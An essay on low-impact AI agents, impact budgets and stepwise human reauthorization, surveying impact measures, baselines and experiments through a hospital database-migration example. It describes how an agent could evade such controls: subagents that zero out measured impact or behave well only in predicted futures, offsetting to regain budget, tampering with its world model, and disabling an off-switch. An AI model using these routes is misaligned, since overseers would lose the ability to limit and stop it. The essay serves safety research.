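# Impact budgets and stepwise human reauthorization: reaching large goals with low-impact AI agents

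## What low-impact agents are and why they would need many approvals

A low-impact agent is an AI system that does its task while changing as little else in the world as it can. The idea comes from AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. *Task-directed AGI*, an online reference entry on Arbital about powerful AI systems that carry out limited tasks, lists low impact as one of the subproblems of making such a system safe. Low impact is attractive because designers who could limit how much an agent changes might not have to tell it everything that people value.

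The obvious objection to low-impact agents is that large goals need large changes. One answer is to divide the work into steps and have humans decide after each one whether to continue. Humans give the agent an impact budget, which is the maximum measured impact it may cause before it must stop. A step is all the work the agent does between one human approval and the next, and it may contain many actions. A checkpoint is the point between two steps where people review the work and decide whether it may go on. Reauthorization is the decision to renew the budget for another step. A large job therefore needs many approvals, and it is unclear whether they keep the total change safe or only slow it down.

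### Why limit impact instead of listing what matters

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015), the philosophers Armstrong and Levinstein consider ordinary instructions such as making paperclips, filtering the spam in an email account, or curing a person's cancer. A weak AI would probably carry these out as people intend, but a very powerful one could follow them literally by turning the Earth's resources into paperclips, shutting down the internet, or killing the patient along with the tumour.

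The usual remedy is to add conditions, such as forbidding the AI to kill or imprison anyone or to take away their happiness or freedom. The list has to grow as the AI becomes more capable and can affect more things. The same problem can arise without superintelligence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. The designer can penalize breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such disruption beforehand. The paper also suggests that the unlisted disruptions would be harmful on average, because the room's present state may reflect what people want.

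A limit on impact would cover the vase, the socket and the wall with one rule. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, describes the hope that low impact is an easier objective to give an AI than the full range of human values. The review connects low impact to a puzzle from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, which is to make an AI put two strawberries, identical down to the cell, on a plate and do nothing else. Nobody can make such strawberries today, so the AI would have to be very capable, and low impact concerns the requirement that it do nothing else.

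It may not be possible to leave human values out entirely, though. Naiff and Goel discuss an AI whose actions push the Earth very slightly off balance, which changes the planets' orbits a billion years later. If impact means the amount of matter displaced, killing every human being would have far less impact than that. Someone therefore has to tell the agent which kinds of change count. This still seems to require fewer value judgments than specifying which changes are good, but it does require some.

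### The penalty formula

Armstrong and Levinstein write the approach in a general form:

U = u − μR

The agent chooses actions to maximize its overall score U, which is its task score u minus its weighted impact penalty μR. The task score measures success at the task, for example how much spam the agent has filtered. The penalty R rises with how much the agent changes the world, and the weight μ (mu) sets how much each unit of impact lowers U.

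They cap the task score u at a level the agent can nearly reach without much difficulty, and leave the penalty R uncapped. Without the cap on u, the agent could accept an enormous penalty whenever it came with a still larger task score.

Most of the difficulty is in calculating R, which requires a baseline (a version of the world for comparison), a rule that turns the difference into a number, and predictions of what the agent's actions will do. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is a world in which nobody ever successfully switched the AI on. A designer must also choose the weight μ. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) treats the baseline, the measure of difference and the weight as three separate choices, each hard in practice.

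### How small effects get in the way

Armstrong states the problem in an April 2015 forum post, *high impact from low impact*: a reduced-impact AI "will, by definition, only have a reduced impact." Alex Turner, who has done much of the later research on impact measures, raises the same worry in *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, where he concedes that it may be much harder to get useful work out of low-impact agents.

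Suppose a hospital keeps its records in 200 databases, and an AI agent has to move all of them to a new system. Each move counts as 1 unit of impact and adds 0.005 to the task score, which rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the whole job. If μ is 0.01, the penalty for each move is twice the gain, so the agent moves nothing. If μ is 0.001, the gain is five times the penalty, so the agent moves all 200 databases without a pause. The switch happens at 0.005, and no value of μ above or below that makes the agent move a few databases and then wait for someone to check. A penalty that grew more steeply with each move could stop the agent part-way, but the rest of the job would then stay undone.

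Armstrong and Levinstein have a related concern about tuning the weight μ. Designers could start with μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein do not think this is especially safe, because nobody knows how wide the useful range is. The designers might lower μ a million times with no result, and the next reduction might skip the useful range and make the AI dangerous. There may also be no useful range. If people learn that the AI has done anything at all, the news could affect economic policy or the future development of AI. An AI that can predict those effects would have to count them as part of its impact, so it would have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact.

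The simplest way to let a large effect through on purpose is to leave the AI's message to its operators out of the penalty. This closes off other ways the AI might influence the world, but the message can still be dangerous.

Another of their schemes splits the task between two AIs. An asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser can deflect it, but a low-impact AI will not aim the laser, since saving the planet is a very large impact. So the operators ask one AI for the horizontal coordinate and tell it to assume that the other AI's answer will be scrambled. On that assumption the laser will miss anyway, so giving the correct coordinate changes little. They ask the other AI for the vertical coordinate and tell it to assume that the first AI's answer will be scrambled. Both AIs give the correct coordinate, so the laser hits the asteroid.

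The trick is ingenious but fragile. A reader of the forum post objected that the AI would surely assign some probability to the operators getting the missing coordinate from somewhere else. Armstrong and Levinstein say that the trick fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other at work, because each would have to act on an assumption it can see is false. But the trick does show that contributions that each count as small can produce a large result together.

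### The loop: budget, act, stop, review, renew

Stepwise approval also builds a large result out of small contributions, but it does not depend on the agent assuming something false. In the hospital it would go like this:

1. The staff set a budget of 5 units of impact.
2. The agent acts. It moves databases, and each move uses 1 unit.
3. After five moves the budget is empty and the agent stops.
4. The staff review the step. They might check that the records arrived complete and that the wards can open them.
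5. If they are satisfied, they renew the budget for another 5 units, and the agent goes back to work. Otherwise they can change the plan or end it.

With 200 databases and 5 units a step, the job takes 40 steps. The staff authorize the first step and then have 39 checkpoints at which they can refuse to continue. They would presumably also want a final review after the fortieth step.

With a penalty weighted by μ, an agent will still accept a large impact if the task is worth enough. With a budget, it must stop when the budget runs out, however valuable the next move looks. The two can work together, with the penalty steering the agent towards the less disruptive way of doing each move and the budget determining when it must stop.

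If the new system garbles records and the damage shows up at review, the budget limits the fault to at most five databases before a person sees it. This assumes that the measure counts the right things and that the agent actually stops. But the budget doesn't limit the total. By the end of step 40, the agent has caused 200 units of measured impact, the same as it would have without a budget.

Armstrong and Levinstein noticed a version of this in 2015, warning that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact even though no single one does. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and to what they produce, but describe this as a patch for one problem, without proof that no others remain. Indifference would not help the hospital much, because the moves are meant to add up. The staff need to know whether other effects are accumulating too.

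### Where the parts come from

The loop is an assembly of ideas that different people put forward separately. None of the works discussed here proposes all of it.

Armstrong and Levinstein proposed the penalty in a paper they wrote in 2015 and posted in 2017. Between those dates, Amodei and colleagues mentioned in passing that a designer might give an agent a limited "budget" of impact, but they did not say how to set one. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, which Turner posted on a forum as TurnTrout in 2018, worked out a budget and introduced attainable utility preservation. This measure counts how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals, and the budget is a multiple of the impact of some tiny reference action. Turner's budget renewed itself at the end of a fixed period without a human decision, so the approvals have to come from outside that proposal.

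They come from forum discussions, some of which predate the formula. In December 2014 an online reading group was reading *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the risks of AI that far exceeds human ability. In the comments on *Superintelligence 13*, the session about limiting what an AI can do, one participant asked what would go wrong if programmers built in breakpoints. The AI would halt and wait for instructions once it was 99.95% sure that it had improved its objective by at least 1%. The programmers could then see where things were heading while the damage was still limited. The participant compared the scheme to hill climbing, a search method that repeatedly takes small steps that improve the result, with a human decision added to every round.

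This differs from the loop mainly in what triggers the halt. The breakpoint measures progress on the task, and 1% of progress could come with almost any amount of side effects. An impact budget is meant to measure the side effects too. The post that opened the session also raised the concern that methods like these may only stall a dangerous AI, without giving people a way to use its full abilities safely. It added that this might be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI could still be very useful, or could at least help people reach a more stable situation.

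Another forum commenter suggested pairing the AI with a human supervisor who tells it explicitly when it may continue. If the task seemed to require a serious side effect, the AI would report this and wait. Someone replied that nearly every decision has some conflicting outcome, because doing one thing means not doing another, so the supervisor could end up making almost all the decisions. A budget is one way to limit these requests, since the agent has to ask only when its allowance runs out.

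In another variation, the allowance grows over time. The post *four ways an impact measure could help alignment* describes an AI that starts with laundry and dishes while it learns what people want, and takes on something like running a corporation only after it has gathered enough evidence. The author offers this as a toy scenario and does not expect it to happen that way.

Parts of this machinery already exist in ordinary software, although it counts resources rather than impact. *Concordat* (2026) describes a programming library for AI agents that tracks tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model processes), calls to outside tools, and dollars. A run stops when any limited amount reaches zero. The model can request certain steps that only an approver supplied by the application can approve or reject. When one agent hands work to another, the library subtracts the second agent's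 allowance from the first's, so they can't both spend it. These limits only work if the accounting is correct. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by giving another agent a negative one. The developers fixed this in the next version.

The laboratory agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) works under a cap on the number of sample injections it may run. A person approves the objective, method, candidate samples and budget once for the whole campaign, and can withdraw the agent's permission to act at any time. This single approval, compared with the hospital's 40, may well be enough when the worst outcome is a wasted batch of samples. Neither cap would protect the hospital's records, because a single cheap tool call can delete a database.

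We don't yet know how many approvals people will tolerate. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) is about agents that change after a person has authorized them, and it sets a fixed ceiling on the authority they can earn. Lowering the ceiling strengthens the protection but interrupts more useful work. The paper proposes that a first study record how often users have to reauthorize an agent, but it reports no such measurements. The hospital faces a similar choice. With a budget of 50 units, the staff would review 4 steps, but a fault could reach 50 databases before anyone looked. With a budget of 1 unit, they would review 200 steps.

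## Choosing what the budget measures

Before the hospital staff can choose between a budget of 1 unit and a budget of 50, they need to know what a unit is. So far, each database has counted as one. A real agent would also fill up disks, slow the network and change passwords, so someone has to choose an impact measure (a rule that turns all these effects into a number) and a baseline for it to compare with. Researchers have proposed several of each, and some combinations would let an agent build a large change out of small ones without using up its budget.

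### Three impact measures

The oldest of the main proposals goes by the name "twenty billion questions". Designers pick an enormous number of unrelated facts about the world, and the AI tries to leave all of them roughly as they would have been without it. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hope that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of these. One version of their penalty is:

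R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

X means that someone switched the AI on, and ¬X means that the AI stayed off. V_w is one complete set of answers to all the questions. R is the largest gap, for any set of answers, between its probability with the AI on and its probability with the AI off. Suppose the only question is whether the pharmacy's ordering system will be working at noon tomorrow. If the chance is 98% with the AI off and 93% with it on, R is 0.05.

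The AI works from its own estimates of the billions of variables, so nobody has to measure them. The designers have to leave out variables that are bound to differ, such as the AI's own electricity use.

Taking the maximum can hide a serious change. With billions of questions, any exact set of answers is extremely unlikely whether the AI is on or off, so the largest gap between the two probabilities could stay tiny. Naiff and Goel give a version that compares the answers themselves and takes the largest difference. But under that rule, an agent that delays 200 appointments by a minute each gets the same score as one that delays a single appointment by a minute, so a budget would need to add the differences up.

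Relative reachability starts from the idea that the worst changes are often the ones nobody can undo. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define it as the average loss in the agent's ability to reach every possible state of the world:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ over all states z of max(reach(s′, z) − reach(s, z), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state and N is the number of possible states. The value of reach(s, z) is 1 if the agent is already in state z and 0 if it can never get there. A discount factor can make the value smaller for states that take longer to reach.

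In a simple example, a room has a left half, a right half and one vase. The agent can be in either half and the vase can be whole or broken, so there are four states. While the vase is whole, the agent can reach all four. Once it breaks the vase, it can reach only the two in which the vase is broken. It has lost two of the four states, so the measure without a discount gives 0.5.

A simpler rule would penalize the agent only if it could no longer get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues reject this rule because it gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so an agent that had broken one would have no reason to avoid breaking the rest.

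Turner's measure, attainable utility preservation (AUP), replaces states with a set of auxiliary goals, which the designer gives the agent besides its real task. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, write the penalty for taking action a in state s as:

penalty(s, a) = Σ over auxiliary goals i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect for goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The designer then divides the penalty by a scale, such as the sum of Q_i(s, ∅) over all goals.

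Take a factory robot with two auxiliary goals, stacking pallets and keeping the floor clean. If it does nothing, it could still earn 8 points for pallets and 12 for the floor. If it knocks over a tin of paint, it could earn 7 and 9. The penalty is 1 + 3 = 4, and dividing by 20 gives 0.2. (Turning such numbers into a budget takes a further choice of unit.)

The auxiliary goals don't have to include what people want. Spilt paint gets in the way of many different goals, so it probably gets in the way of what people want too.

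AUP counts gains in ability as well as losses, even harmless gains such as a robot becoming better at cleaning. This matters when humans are about to switch the agent off. Doing nothing would leave it unable to pursue any goal, while hiding from them would preserve its ability to pursue all of them. Hiding is therefore a gain relative to doing nothing, and a measure that counted only losses would not penalize it.

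AUP and relative reachability both depend on what the agent can do, whereas twenty billion questions depends on the state of the world. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is infeasible outside toy worlds, while AUP needs one estimate of attainable reward for each auxiliary goal. For the hospital, AUP with a few well-chosen goals, such as opening any patient's record or restoring yesterday's backup, seems the most practical of the three. Somebody would still have to choose the goals, and a change that affected none of them would use none of the budget.

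### What five small changes add up to

Suppose the hospital agent moves five databases in one step, and each move uses 2% of a shared disk. The disk was 60% free when the agent started. Meanwhile, the wards save their own files and use another 4%, so the disk is 46% free at the end of the step. The baseline determines how much of this 14-point drop counts against the agent.

| Baseline | The world used for comparison | Reading after the fifth move |
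|---|---|---|
| Initial state | The disk when the agent started, 60% free | 14 points |
| Initial inaction | The disk if the agent had never acted, 56% free | 10 points |
| Stepwise inaction | The disk if the agent had skipped only its latest move, 48% free | 2 points |

"Stepwise" here refers to single actions, not to the longer steps between checkpoints. The stepwise baseline resets at every action, so each of the five moves gives a reading of 2. If the only rule is a limit of 3 points per action, the agent never breaks it and can continue until the disk is full. The budget has to add the readings together to get the correct total of 10.

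When nothing else in the world is moving, the sum can't come out too low. Write V for whatever the measure tracks, such as the agent's ability to pursue one auxiliary goal, and s₀ to s₅ for the states before, between and after the moves. Then:

|V(s₅) − V(s₀)| ≤ |V(s₁) − V(s₀)| + |V(s₂) − V(s₁)| + … + |V(s₅) − V(s₄)|

The sum can be much larger than the total change, since if an agent moves a file and then moves it back, both moves count toward the sum. The guarantee requires the same unit throughout. It also fails once the world has processes of its own, because an action can start one that does damage later.

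### Interference and offsetting

The initial state baseline gave 14 points because it counted the wards' files as the agent's impact. An agent under that baseline could lower its measured impact by stopping the wards from saving files. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. Their example is a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent has an incentive to take the dish off the belt.

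The initial inaction baseline avoids this, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. Its weakness is offsetting, where the agent takes extra actions to cancel its measured impact. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a vase about to fall off a conveyor belt and break. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt. But the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays whole. To end the penalty, the agent can put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

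A budget could make this worse. If it limits how far the world may be from the initial inaction baseline, the agent can regain budget by undoing earlier changes. After moving five databases, the hospital agent could move one back and spend the recovered unit elsewhere, even though the wards have started using the database in its new place. Naiff and Goel worry most about undoing old changes, because other people may have made decisions that depend on them.

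Some offsetting is desirable. Naiff and Goel also mention a robot that opens the front door to go shopping and should close it on the way out. In the vase case, the problem arises partly because the agent gets its reward only once, at the moment of rescue. If it earned a reward for every moment the vase was safe, it would have less reason to put the vase back in danger.

Under the stepwise baseline, undoing a change does not restore the budget it used. The rescue counts once, when the agent makes it, and putting the vase back counts as a second change. This suits a budget well, but it means that repairs use up budget too. A hospital agent that garbled a record on its last permitted move could not fix it. That may be acceptable if a human reviews the work straight afterwards, but much less so if the staff don't look until the next morning.

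### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

Suppose an agent puts a vase on the moving belt. The vase is still whole when the agent lets go, so the simplest stepwise measure shows little change. By the time the vase breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing in the last step. The damage is therefore never counted against the agent, even when the measurements from all the steps are added up.

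In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent will shut down unless it disables an off-switch within its first two turns. The only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every turn that the agent stays on. With the discount factor γ of 0.996 from their experiments, disabling the switch at once makes 1/(1 − γ) = 250 points attainable. Doing nothing for one turn leaves 249 points attainable, because the agent could still disable the switch on its second turn. The penalty for disabling the switch at once is the difference, 1 point. If the penalty were measured against an actual shutdown, it would be 250.

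The usual fix is an inaction rollout, which predicts what happens if the agent takes the action and then does nothing for some time. The designer compares this with a prediction in which the agent does nothing from the start. The vase breaks in the first prediction and survives in the second, so the agent incurs a penalty when it puts the vase on the belt. Turner and colleagues compare the two predictions at a single later moment. Krakovna and colleagues average over the whole future, giving less weight to distant moments, so that damage still counts if it happens after the moment a single comparison would have used.

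Rollouts require a good model of the world and a situation where doing nothing is sensible. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where a driver who does nothing crashes. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car makes no difference, so an AI driver would not be penalized for it.

The hospital could run into both problems. An agent halfway through moving a database should not simply stop. An agent might also write a script that moves the other 195 databases overnight. Under the plain stepwise measure, saving that script has an impact close to zero. A rollout that covers the next hour gives the same result, but one that covers the whole night would include the moves.

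Naiff and Goel discuss a compromise that fits the approval loop rather well. The agent chooses a whole plan for a fixed period, and the measure compares that plan with doing nothing for the same period. This is in effect an initial inaction baseline that starts at the beginning of the period. If the period ran from one checkpoint to the next, the measure would count the five moves together and allow the agent to close doors it had opened. The agent could still do some harmful offsetting within the period, and the measure would not count damage that occurred afterwards. It is also unclear what happens to the earlier total when a new period brings a new baseline.

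### Emptying the measure with a subagent

In a forum post, *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong argues that an agent can completely defeat the stepwise baseline by building a subagent (a second agent) that shares its goal, and then doing nothing itself. The baseline is the world in which the first agent does nothing, which is now the actual world, so every reading is zero whatever the subagent does. The argument applies to every impact measure, including twenty billion questions, at least in a world without chance events.

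The initial inaction baseline handles subagents better. If the budget measures changes in the world, as twenty billion questions does, the subagent's actions count as departures from the baseline just as the agent's own would. Measures of what the agent can do are weaker against subagents. According to Naiff and Goel's summary of Armstrong's results, an agent can use a subagent to get round a rule against gaining abilities, because the new power belongs to the subagent, but not a rule against losing them.

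Krakovna replied that Armstrong's case was about delayed effects, which rollouts are meant to catch. A rollout from the moment after the agent builds the subagent would include whatever the subagent goes on to do. The agent avoids the penalty only if the subagent achieves none of the auxiliary goals, and a designer can choose goals that prevent this. For example, one goal could reward every state except the one that existed just before the agent built the subagent. The world stays in that state in a rollout without the subagent but leaves it at least once in a rollout with the subagent, so the agent is penalized.

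Stuart Armstrong answered that this would require a general way to recognize a subagent, which he thinks may be impossible. He also said that the penalty for building a subagent has to be larger than the penalty for doing the work without one, so showing that a penalty exists is not enough. The agent is penalized only once, when it builds the subagent. A subagent could also control the world very precisely, which might keep that penalty low. Building one might therefore incur a smaller penalty than almost any other useful action.

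Krakovna disagreed about recognition, since her example requires only that the designer identify the starting state. She accepted that the size of the penalty matters and said the size would reflect whatever the subagent did in the rollout.

Her reply seems right if the subagent behaves in reality as it does in the prediction, but Armstrong later argued that it need not. A rollout describes a future in which the agent stays idle, and the agent could signal to the subagent that they aren't in that future. The subagent would then have to behave well only in the predicted future, which it would know isn't real.

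The hospital can deal with part of this problem outside the formula. Its overnight script is a very simple subagent. The staff could meter the record systems, so that every move counts whichever program makes it. They could also count any work the agent delegates against the agent's budget, as the Concordat library does with tokens and dollars. Neither method would catch a subagent that works somewhere the staff are not metering.

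### Tests in gridworlds

Researchers first tried these designs in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds laid out in squares. The results, from 2018 and 2019, are now mostly of historical interest, but they show how much the choice of baseline matters.

Krakovna and colleagues trained simple learning agents on the sushi and vase problems, and on a third in which the agent has to push a box aside without wedging it in a corner. They trained each agent for 10,000 rounds and averaged the results for each combination of measure and baseline over 20 runs. With the initial state baseline, relative reachability and AUP both made the agent take the sushi off the belt. With the initial inaction baseline, most versions made the agent put the vase back on the belt. One form of relative reachability avoided this because it penalises only irreversible losses, so taking the vase off the belt incurs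 no penalty for the agent to offset. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and AUP did well on all three problems.

The researchers helped their agents by trying eight penalty weights on each problem and keeping the one that scored best on a hidden measure of good behaviour. A designer in the real world would not have that score.

Turner and colleagues tested agents on five problems, using 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. The agent had to avoid cornering a crate, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. The agent using AUP with the stepwise baseline and rollouts passed all five. The agent using relative reachability, with the initial inaction baseline and a penalty that counted only losses, disabled the off-switch and put the vase back.

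They then changed one part of AUP at a time. With the initial state as the baseline, the agent blocked the pallet and disabled the switch. With initial inaction as the baseline, it put the vase back. The agent also disabled the switch when AUP counted only losses, and so did a version that could not plan ahead with rollouts. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass every problem too if it used the same baseline and counted gains. So these tests are better evidence for the effects of the baseline and of counting gains than for whether AUP or relative reachability is the better measure.

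Each gridworld contained only one possible side effect, and it happened almost immediately. Results from these gridworlds therefore can't show whether a measure works when there are hundreds of small side effects.

### AUP in SafeLife

A year later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reported a harder test in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, so patterns can spread and collapse long after a player touches them. The agents' task was to build grey patterns or remove red ones. The grid also contained green patterns, and the agents neither gained nor lost reward for disturbing them. Damage to the green patterns counted as the side effect.

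SafeLife has billions of states, too many for goals that treat each one separately. Instead, the agent first took 100,000 random moves, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number. The only auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The agent spent the next million moves learning how well it could pursue this goal, and the last 3.9 million learning the real task with the AUP penalty. It was compared with an agent that used the same learning method, PPO, without a penalty.

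| Task | Side effects with AUP, compared with PPO alone | Reward with AUP, compared with PPO alone |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The researchers scored damage by comparing the green cells at the end with how they would have looked if the game had run without the agent. This is an initial inaction baseline, while the penalty in training used the stepwise one. The experiment therefore gives some evidence on whether penalizing single actions limits total damage. The penalty reduced total damage in all four tasks, but more than a quarter of it remained even in the best case.

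The researchers also tried penalizing the agent for every cell that differed from the start of the game. On the tasks where nothing moved by itself, this kept side effects low, and on two of these tasks lower than AUP did, but the agents earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing. With AUP, the agent became more cautious as the researchers raised the penalty weight, and eventually stopped moving.

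### Penalties in training and penalties at the moment of choice

The SafeLife agents were penalized for impact only during training. Turner's early work on AUP treated reward as a way of specifying an agent's goal, which he now considers a serious misconception. He thinks reward mostly determines how strongly each experience changes the system during training. A system trained under an impact penalty may have learned habits that happened to score well, such as walking around green cells. It does not necessarily aim for low impact, and it may not keep those habits in a new environment.

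The warning matters less for the planning agents in the gridworlds, which calculated the penalty each time they chose an action. The warning is also a good reason to keep the hospital's meter outside the agent, so that the limit holds whatever the agent has learned.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) also applies the penalty at the moment of choice, in a test with language models. It adapts AUP by replacing the auxiliary goals with several weaker models that act as overseers. Each overseer scores every action the main agent could take. The penalty for an action is the total difference between those scores and the scores for a cautious baseline action. The system picks the action that maximizes usefulness minus λ times the penalty. The weight λ rises after a harmful choice and falls a little after a harmless one, which steers the rate of harm towards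 a target that people set in advance.

Overman and Bayati tried this on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which the player can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. The main agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the five overseers were copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, told to watch for different kinds of wrongdoing. In one game, over ten runs of 100 actions, the agent committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5% without the penalty. With targets of 5%, 10% and 15%, the rates were 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%. The agent's average game reward was 54.0 without the penalty, about the same at the 15% target, and 39.5 at the 5% target. They also tested the method on coding tasks, where the rate of harmful choices again stayed close to the targets.

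This is only partly a test of low impact. The games offer no way to do nothing, so the baseline was the action that another copy of Sonnet 4.5 judged to have the fewest violations. The penalty only had to keep the agent close to that action, which is easier than working out how much an action changes the world.

The method also controls the rate of violations, while a budget controls a total. At a rate of 10.9%, the agent commits about 11 violations in 100 actions, and would commit about 109 in 1,000 if the rate held. Overman and Bayati say their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The method would also be a poor fit for the hospital if one of those violations deleted a database.

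## Setting the size of the budget

The factory robot that knocked over a tin of paint had an AUP penalty of 0.2. No one can tell from this number alone whether the robot should be free to do this every day, once a year or never. To turn penalties into a budget, someone has to choose a unit and then decide how many units to allow. In the design Turner posted in 2018, the unit comes from one trivial action. People set the number of units, starting low and raising it until the agent is useful.

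### One paperclip as the unit

Turner imagines a small machine that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip whenever the agent sends it a signal. He calls the AUP penalty for sending that signal ImpactUnit. The designers pick a whole number N, and the budget is N × ImpactUnit. With N = 50, the agent may cause about as much impact as making fifty paperclips would. It compares plans by this score:

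score = u − Σ penalty(action) / (N × ImpactUnit)

Here u is the task score, between 0 and 1, and the sum covers every action in the plan. For each action, the agent calculates the effect immediately afterwards and the effect at the end of the plan, and uses the larger.

This is the earlier formula U = u − μR with μ = 1/(N × ImpactUnit). The designers still have to choose N, but deciding how many paperclips' worth of change they can tolerate is easier than choosing μ directly.

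The agent re-estimates ImpactUnit at every moment, because the effect of making a paperclip depends on the circumstances. An agent could therefore enlarge its own budget by making paperclips more disruptive. To prevent this, Turner assigns a penalty of 1.01, after the division, to any action that the agent expects to raise the unit. Any penalty above 1 rules an action out, for reasons given below. He also suggests measuring 50 similar small actions, taking the smallest reading above zero, and never letting the unit rise above its lowest value so far. If the unit is too small, the budget is only stricter than intended.

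Dividing by zero is impossible, so if the unit is zero, every action except doing nothing gets the 1.01 penalty and the agent does nothing. The unit is zero if the agent is certain that someone will switch it off before the end of its planning period, whatever it does. It could pursue no goals after that, so making a paperclip would change nothing. Staff who switch the agent off for each review and restart it afterwards might run into this problem. One of Turner's open questions is how an agent should reason about being switched off and on again.

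### Why the agent never takes an action that exceeds the budget

The scaled penalty is the penalty divided by N × ImpactUnit. Suppose an action has a scaled penalty of 1.2.

1. The task score can't exceed 1, so a plan with this action in it scores at most 1 − 1.2 = −0.2.
2. No later action can recover the loss, because the formula adds up absolute values and the total never falls.
3. Doing nothing has no penalty and a task score of at least 0, so it scores at least 0.

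The agent picks the plan with the highest score, so it prefers doing nothing to any plan that contains the action. For the same reason, it prefers doing nothing to a plan whose small penalties add up to more than 1.

The limit is tighter for most plans. The agent compares each plan with doing nothing, so it accepts a plan only if the scaled penalty is no larger than the gain in the task score u. A plan that raises u from 0 to 0.3 can use at most 30% of the budget, and only a plan that raises it from 0 to 1 can use all of it.

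The ceiling on the task score matters here for the same reason as in the earlier formula. A reader of Turner's later writing on penalty strength wanted a hard limit on impact instead, to rule out a plan with an impact of 10^50 and a utility of 10^1000. The reply was that utility lies between 0 and 1, so such a plan can't exist.

### Turner's paint example

Turner works through a case with N = 1 and ImpactUnit = 0.5. An agent stands beside a bucket of paint and a closet with a one-way door. It can do nothing, knock over the bucket, which paints the next square, or enter the closet for good. Its task is to paint the square. The four auxiliary goals, each weighted 1/4, are that the square is painted, the square is unpainted, the agent is in the closet, and the agent is outside the closet.

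| Action | Auxiliary goals that become unattainable | Penalty | Scaled penalty | Task score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knock over the paint | Square unpainted | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Enter the closet | Square painted, agent outside | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The agent knocks over the paint and then does nothing. The scaled penalty for entering the closet is exactly 1, so the bound alone doesn't quite exclude it. The agent stays out because entering the closet doesn't help with its task. Raising N to 4 would reduce the scaled penalty to 1/4, but the final score for entering would still be below zero. A larger budget makes an impact acceptable only if that impact helps with the task.

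Disabling an off-switch often does help. In another of Turner's examples, the agent thinks there is a 95% chance that a human will switch it off. Being switched off would make all its auxiliary goals unattainable, so disabling the switch has a penalty of 0.95. Dividing by 0.5 gives 1.9, and the agent leaves the switch alone. But with N = 2, the scaled penalty is only 0.95, so an agent that could gain more than that by staying on would disable the switch. Turner expects the scaled penalty for avoiding shutdown to be far above 1 for cautious choices of N and the unit, but in this example the unit is very coarse, and one increase in N is enough to remove that protection.

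### What the bound depends on

The bound holds only if the agent chooses its actions by this formula, which the SafeLife agents do not, and only if doing nothing is safe. The penalty also reflects only the impact the agent expects. If a hospital agent wrongly believes a database has a backup, it will give a low penalty to deleting it, and the formula will allow the deletion. Turner thinks an agent with a very poor model of the world is unlikely to cause a large impact unless someone puts it near the means of doing so. The hospital agent is already near those means, because it needs access to every patient's records.

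Naiff and Goel are more worried that an agent would change its own world model so that its plans appeared to have low impact. They think an agent would have more incentive to do this than to tamper with a reward signal, because it would also free the agent to pursue its goals in the real world. Armstrong and Levinstein had noticed the same weakness in their own design, where the AI calculates R with its own probability estimates. They are not fully reassured by the argument that an AI committed to low impact would preserve that commitment when it modified itself.

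Even with a perfect model, the same N can be stricter for one agent than for another, depending on how finely their actions are divided. Dividing an action into smaller ones and penalizing each separately can raise the total penalty but never lower it, while the reference action remains a single action. An agent that moves a database with 300 separate commands may therefore use more of its budget than one that runs a single script, although the result is the same. The staff would have to settle what counts as one action before comparing budgets.

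A more capable agent can also get more done with the same N. Turner expects that an agent with a solar system's worth of computing hardware would have roughly the same budget, because it keeps recalculating the unit, but might make several times as many paperclips. This suits stepwise approval, since a more capable agent could need fewer steps without a larger budget.

### The right number for one hospital step

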